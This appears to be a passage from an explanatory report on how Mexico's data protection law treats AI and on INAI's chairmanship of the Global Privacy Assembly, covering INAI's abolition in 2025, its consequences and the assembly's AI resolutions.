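Companies had no such duty under the old law and have none under the new one. Pietrasanta considers this a missed opportunity and cites FAN ID, a system Mexico's football federation used for spectators. When INAI reviewed the federation's assessment in 2022, it had to apply rules written for public bodies, which led to disputes and irregularities. The lack of a duty for companies is probably the widest gap between Mexican law and the resolutions on AI, because in 2023 the members made an impact assessment a condition of training AI on personal data. Even for public bodies, the procedure was incomplete in December 2025 because the government had not issued new detailed rules for assessments.

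The consent rules also give developers some leeway. Companies may generally rely on tacit consent, and they need no consent for data from publicly accessible sources unless the data has an unlawful origin. It is debatable whether a hobby forum counts as publicly accessible, and a lender that copied posts from one would still have to respect principles such as purpose and proportionality. But R3D's concern that broad exceptions weaken people's control over their data seems justified here.

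The Secretariat for Anti-Corruption and Good Government, a federal ministry, now handles enforcement. Pietrasanta points out that, unlike INAI, it is not autonomous or run by a board of commissioners, and that the new private-sector law drops the duty to report to Congress every year. Without those reports, it will be harder to find out how often people use the new right against companies, or whether they succeed.

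Legislators have since proposed separate laws on AI. *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Guerra, 2025), a Senate bill put forward in December 2025, would cover both the public and private sectors. Ruiz Ruiz (2026) proposed a national AI law in February 2026.

On 29 January 2026, between the two bills, the science ministry (Secihti) and the federal digital agency (ATDT) issued a declaration of ethics, the *Principios de Chapultepec*. One of its principles is that nobody should automate a decision they cannot explain. People should be able to find out when an automated system supported a decision, understand roughly how, and reconstruct the process. Secihti adds that there must always be responsible authorities, review procedures and ways to correct mistakes. These requirements are close to what the assembly's members asked for in 2020, and stricter on unexplainable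 decisions. But the declaration is a statement of good practice rather than a law, and neither of the bodies that issued it enforces data protection.

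## How did INAI lead the assembly, and what happened when Mexico abolished it?

INAI chaired the assembly from October 2021 to 17 December 2024. On that day the Executive Committee chose a replacement at an extraordinary meeting because a constitutional reform was about to dissolve INAI, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA elects Bulgarian Commission as Interim Chair*. Mexico closed the institute three months later.

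### From a new name to the chair

In 2019 the conference was changing from an annual meeting into a permanent organisation and wanted a name that reflected the change. Mexico proposed several names and logos, drawing on ideas from other members. The Executive Committee put the options to the membership over the summer, and the conference became the Global Privacy Assembly later that year. The new name may well have come from Mexico's list, since the consultation started from it.

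INAI won the bid to host the 2021 meeting over one other authority, and held the 43rd assembly online that October because of the pandemic. It included the first open session since the 2019 meeting in Tirana, with panels on AI, mass data processing, vaccine passports, surveillance and data ethics. The theme was a "human centric approach". According to the Global Privacy Assembly, Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner, who was finishing three years as chair, told participants that she was sorry to miss Mexico's hospitality in person, but that a successful digital event was a real achievement.

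INAI took over from Denham that month. Executive Committee members serve a two-year term and may seek a second. Mexico was completing its first term in May 2023 and could stand again, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *74th GPA Executive Committee* (2023). INAI began its second term in October 2023, when the members met in Bermuda.

INAI held the chair as an institution, not through one named person. Its president, Blanca Lilia Ibarra Cadena, chaired the committee at first. In November 2023 she told colleagues that she would step down as president on 11 December but remain a commissioner. Another commissioner, Josefina Román Vergara, chaired the March 2024 meeting, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *79th GPA Executive Committee Agenda* (2024). The assembly's *81st GPA Executive Committee Agenda* (2024) shows that INAI's new president, Adrián Alcalá Méndez, chaired the June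 meeting.

### What INAI did with the post

By June 2022, early in its leadership of the assembly, INAI was building ties with the United Nations and the OECD and had announced a strategy to involve all five world regions more, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *69th GPA Executive Committee* (2022). It is unclear how much these efforts achieved.

INAI's work on the secretariat had a clearer result. While INAI held the chair, its own staff ran the secretariat, which organises meetings, keeps the minutes and handles applications. Members had decided at the 2021 meeting to replace this arrangement with a permanent office funded by membership fees. In November 2022 Beatriz de Anchorena, the head of Argentina's authority, had just taken over the strategy subcommittee and called the new office a key objective, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Executive Committee* (2024).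 A selection subcommittee made its recommendation in May 2023, and at its Bermuda meeting the assembly chose the National Privacy Commission of the Philippines. In October 2024 Román Vergara offered INAI's help with the handover, according to Global Privacy Assembly minutes (2024).

As of September 2024, 83 members, or 65%, had not paid their fees, according to minutes from the Global Privacy Assembly (2024). Possible reasons included invoices sent to general email addresses, a deadline that was still months away and no way to pay by credit card. The Philippine office planned newsletters, announcements and regular reminders. At the end of December, 83 members still had not paid and 47 had, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *85th Meeting of the GPA Executive Committee* (2025).

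Pansy Tlakula, who chairs South Africa's regulator, pointed out that members had paid no fees when Mexico ran the secretariat. INAI had presumably covered the cost, which was generous but made the assembly dependent on one country's budget. Under the old system, the assembly would have lost its office when Mexico closed INAI. The new secretariat was ready just in time, although nobody had planned it for that reason.

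INAI also backed resolutions on how regulators should work. In 2023 it co-sponsored one on global data protection standards. A year later, in Jersey, it sponsored the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the GPA Rules and Procedures* (2024), which updated rules that INAI's predecessor, IFAI, had helped prepare in 2011. At the same meeting, on 1 November 2024, it co-sponsored the *Resolution on Data Free Flow with Trust* (2024), a German and EU text on letting personal data cross borders safely.

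In November 2023, during INAI's chairmanship, the head of Spain's authority complained that large technology companies were sponsoring the assembly's meetings while regulators were investigating them. The problem was an old one, as Google's logo had hung behind the podium in Mexico City 12 years earlier. In a letter, the Spanish official warned that such sponsorship could damage the assembly's legitimacy and that expensive venues kept some delegations away. Committee members gave their views, but the Global Privacy Assembly's *78th GPA Executive Committee Agenda* (2023) records no decision. The same minutes list INAI among the winners of the assembly's 2023 awards, in the "responsibility" category. Because INAI was chairing the assembly at the time, the prize is not strong evidence of how well it regulated at home.

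### Chairing without a quorum

From 1 April 2023, while INAI was chairing the Global Privacy Assembly, INAI's board could not lawfully meet. It needed five commissioners for a quorum but had only four, because politicians had not filled the other three of its seven seats. The board makes INAI's main decisions collectively, so INAI could not make them until August, when Mexico's Supreme Court allowed the four commissioners to meet.

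INAI remained chair throughout. On 27 April Ibarra Cadena led a video meeting of the executive committee, which Román Vergara also attended. The committee reviewed plans for the Bermuda meeting and renewed the mandate of the 14 outside experts who advise the assembly. The AI working group was due to present only a report that year, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *73rd GPA Executive Committee* (2023). By July it was also preparing the resolutions on generative AI and employment.

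The committee met again on 25 May for 50 minutes. Members discussed the new secretariat, the elections and whether the OECD, which is only an observer, could co-chair a working group. INAI said it had already asked members twice for volunteers and found none. Morocco's authority proposed a new group on investigating spyware and stressed that regulators need independence for such work. INAI asked for the proposal in writing.

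Neither set of minutes mentions INAI's missing quorum. The minutes are short, so someone may have raised it without the secretariat, which was INAI's own staff, recording it. Still, the committee was discussing whether Mexico would seek a second term while INAI's board was unable to meet, which seems a natural time to ask about the quorum.

INAI may not have broken any of the assembly's rules. It was still independent in law, and a commissioner and some staff can chair an international committee without a ruling by INAI's full board. The accreditation criteria have a weakness, however, because they concern an authority's legal status and powers. A government can leave those unchanged and still stop a regulator from working by not appointing anyone to run it.

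### The end of INAI

The government wanted to abolish INAI and several other autonomous bodies as part of what it called "organic simplification". It argued that they cost too much and duplicated work that ministries could do. INAI's role in the assembly can't have cost much, because the Philippine secretariat budgeted only about $218,600 for 2025, three-quarters of it for staff. United Nations rapporteurs objected to the abolition. The main objection to the plan is that a ministry would have to police the government it belongs to. Saving money is a reasonable aim, but it does not answer that objection.

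The Official Gazette published the constitutional reform on 20 December 2024. Three days earlier, and less than seven weeks after the Jersey meeting, the Executive Committee had unanimously chosen Bulgaria's Commission for Personal Data Protection as interim chair until October 2025. Its representative, Ventsislav Karadjov, had led the commission since 2014 and had been deputy chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's national regulators.

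The appointment was probably temporary because of the rules INAI had just sponsored. Under those rules, the closed session elects the chair, and the members were not due to meet again until September 2025.

INAI took part for a few more weeks. On 3 February 2025 Haroldo Sánchez, its head of international affairs, represented Román Vergara at the committee's first meeting under Karadjov. Karadjov thanked Mexico for its help with the "unexpected transition" and asked whether it wanted to stay on the strategy subcommittee. Sánchez said this would not be possible in INAI's current situation.

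A month before INAI closed, his colleague Mariana Gómez nevertheless volunteered to help the secretariat with unpaid fees in Latin America. She also said that INAI was still uploading a resolution on surveillance to the assembly's website, because members had voted on it online after the Jersey meeting.

Mexico's new data protection laws abolished INAI in March 2025. On 2 June the secretariat told the committee that Morocco's and INAI's seats would be up for election in September, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *87th Meeting of the GPA Executive Committee* (2025). INAI had held its seat since 2021, so its second term was due to end then anyway. Mexico therefore lost about nine months as chair. It also lost its national member, which is more serious because that loss has no end date.

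It also left Latin America unrepresented on the committee. The six authorities at the June meeting came from Bulgaria, Morocco, Jersey, South Korea, Dubai and South Africa. South Korea's authority, which was organising the September assembly in Seoul, said it was still looking for speakers from Latin America, Africa and the Middle East.

The Global Privacy Assembly recorded INAI's abolition on 19 September 2025, at the end of that year's accreditation resolution. It attributed the abolition to "Mexico's constitutional reforms and legislative actions" and did not criticise it. The same resolution listed four members that had chosen to withdraw, including a Belgian police supervisory body and the data protection commissioner of the Swiss canton of Zug. INAI had ceased to exist, rather than withdrawing or being expelled.

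### Could the ministry take INAI's seat?

The Secretariat for Anti-Corruption and Good Government, the ministry that took over INAI's data protection work, would have to apply as a new member, and its main difficulty would be meeting the independence criterion. It is run by a cabinet minister whom the president can appoint and dismiss, and it supervises how other ministries handle personal data. If one of those ministries misused a health database, the secretariat would have to investigate a ministry that answers to the same president. It would also have to show that data protection is one of its principal mandates, although its name suggests other priorities.

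The 2025 dispute over Saudi Arabia's authority shows that assembly members do scrutinize authorities. Among other things, they asked about changes to the Saudi authority's board. Mexico's ministry has no board, so it might face harder questions.

But the assembly did eventually admit the Saudi authority. It might also accept a Mexican application, especially as its rules require only "appropriate" independence and many members would probably like Mexico back. The assembly would then find it difficult to explain why it has an independence criterion, since it would have accepted a ministry in place of an autonomous institute that had chaired it.

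The ministry does not seem to have applied for membership in 2025. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Minutes of the 88th GPA Executive Committee* (2025) record four membership applications that summer. The four new members in the September resolution were from Singapore, Jamaica, Ecuador and Saudi Arabia, and none of the new observers was Mexican. There is no evidence that the ministry has applied since.

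### Mexican support for resolutions since 2025

Mexico kept some presence in the assembly through a state institute, Infoem, which covers the State of Mexico and its municipalities. In September 2025 Infoem sponsored the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution adopted on Digital Education, Privacy and Personal Data Protection* (2025). Its co-sponsors included the French and Georgian authorities, British Columbia's privacy commissioner and the ombudsman of the city of Buenos Aires. Infoem had already shared the assembly's 2023 award for education and public awareness with Germany's federal authority.

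A Mexican body led this resolution, one of only three that year, six months after INAI closed. INAI had only co-sponsored the three earlier AI texts. But Infoem can't replace INAI, because a state institute has no authority over companies across Mexico or over the federal government. It is also unclear how long the state institutes will last now that INAI is gone.

The other two resolutions of 2025 were about AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) contrasts this narrow focus with the five resolutions of 2024 and seven of 2023, which ranged from surveillance to health research. Australia's authority sponsored the resolution on training data, with co-sponsors including Canada, Italy and New Zealand. It covers the personal data developers use to pre-train a model on large collections of material, train it further and fine-tune it for particular tasks. Training data was also the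 part of the 2023 generative AI resolution that mattered most to the lender scraping hobby forums.

Canada's authority submitted the other text for the AI working group, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). Its co-sponsors included Argentina, Belgium, France and the EDPS. The resolution covered the same subject as the group's earlier project on human review, which "the Mexican DPA" had supported. If that DPA was INAI, it helped with the preparatory work but no longer existed when the members voted.

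The members had planned to meet next in Dubai in December 2026, but they met in Brussels from 16 to 19 November, alongside a privacy industry congress, as the Global Privacy Assembly had announced. They adopted one resolution on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and another on AI in education. The agenda also included privacy-protecting technologies, according to Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026).

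CNIL's *AI and Education* lists the education text's 11 principles. Several repeat the 2023 resolution, including those on a legal basis for using data, a limited purpose, impact assessments and privacy by design. The first is more specific to schools and makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration. Another covers procurement and data processing contracts, which is sensible because schools usually buy their AI tools from companies and have little control over how the tools work.

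The members also committed to raise awareness of the risks, encourage one another to write further guidelines, promote the text to policymakers at home, work with international and children's organisations, stress the need for a legal framework for AI in schools, and share what they learn. Most of this depends on a national authority that can give advice and press for new laws. INAI could have done this in Mexico, as it did with its 2022 AI recommendations. The ministry could still use the text as a guide, but without a seat in the assembly it has made none of these commitments.
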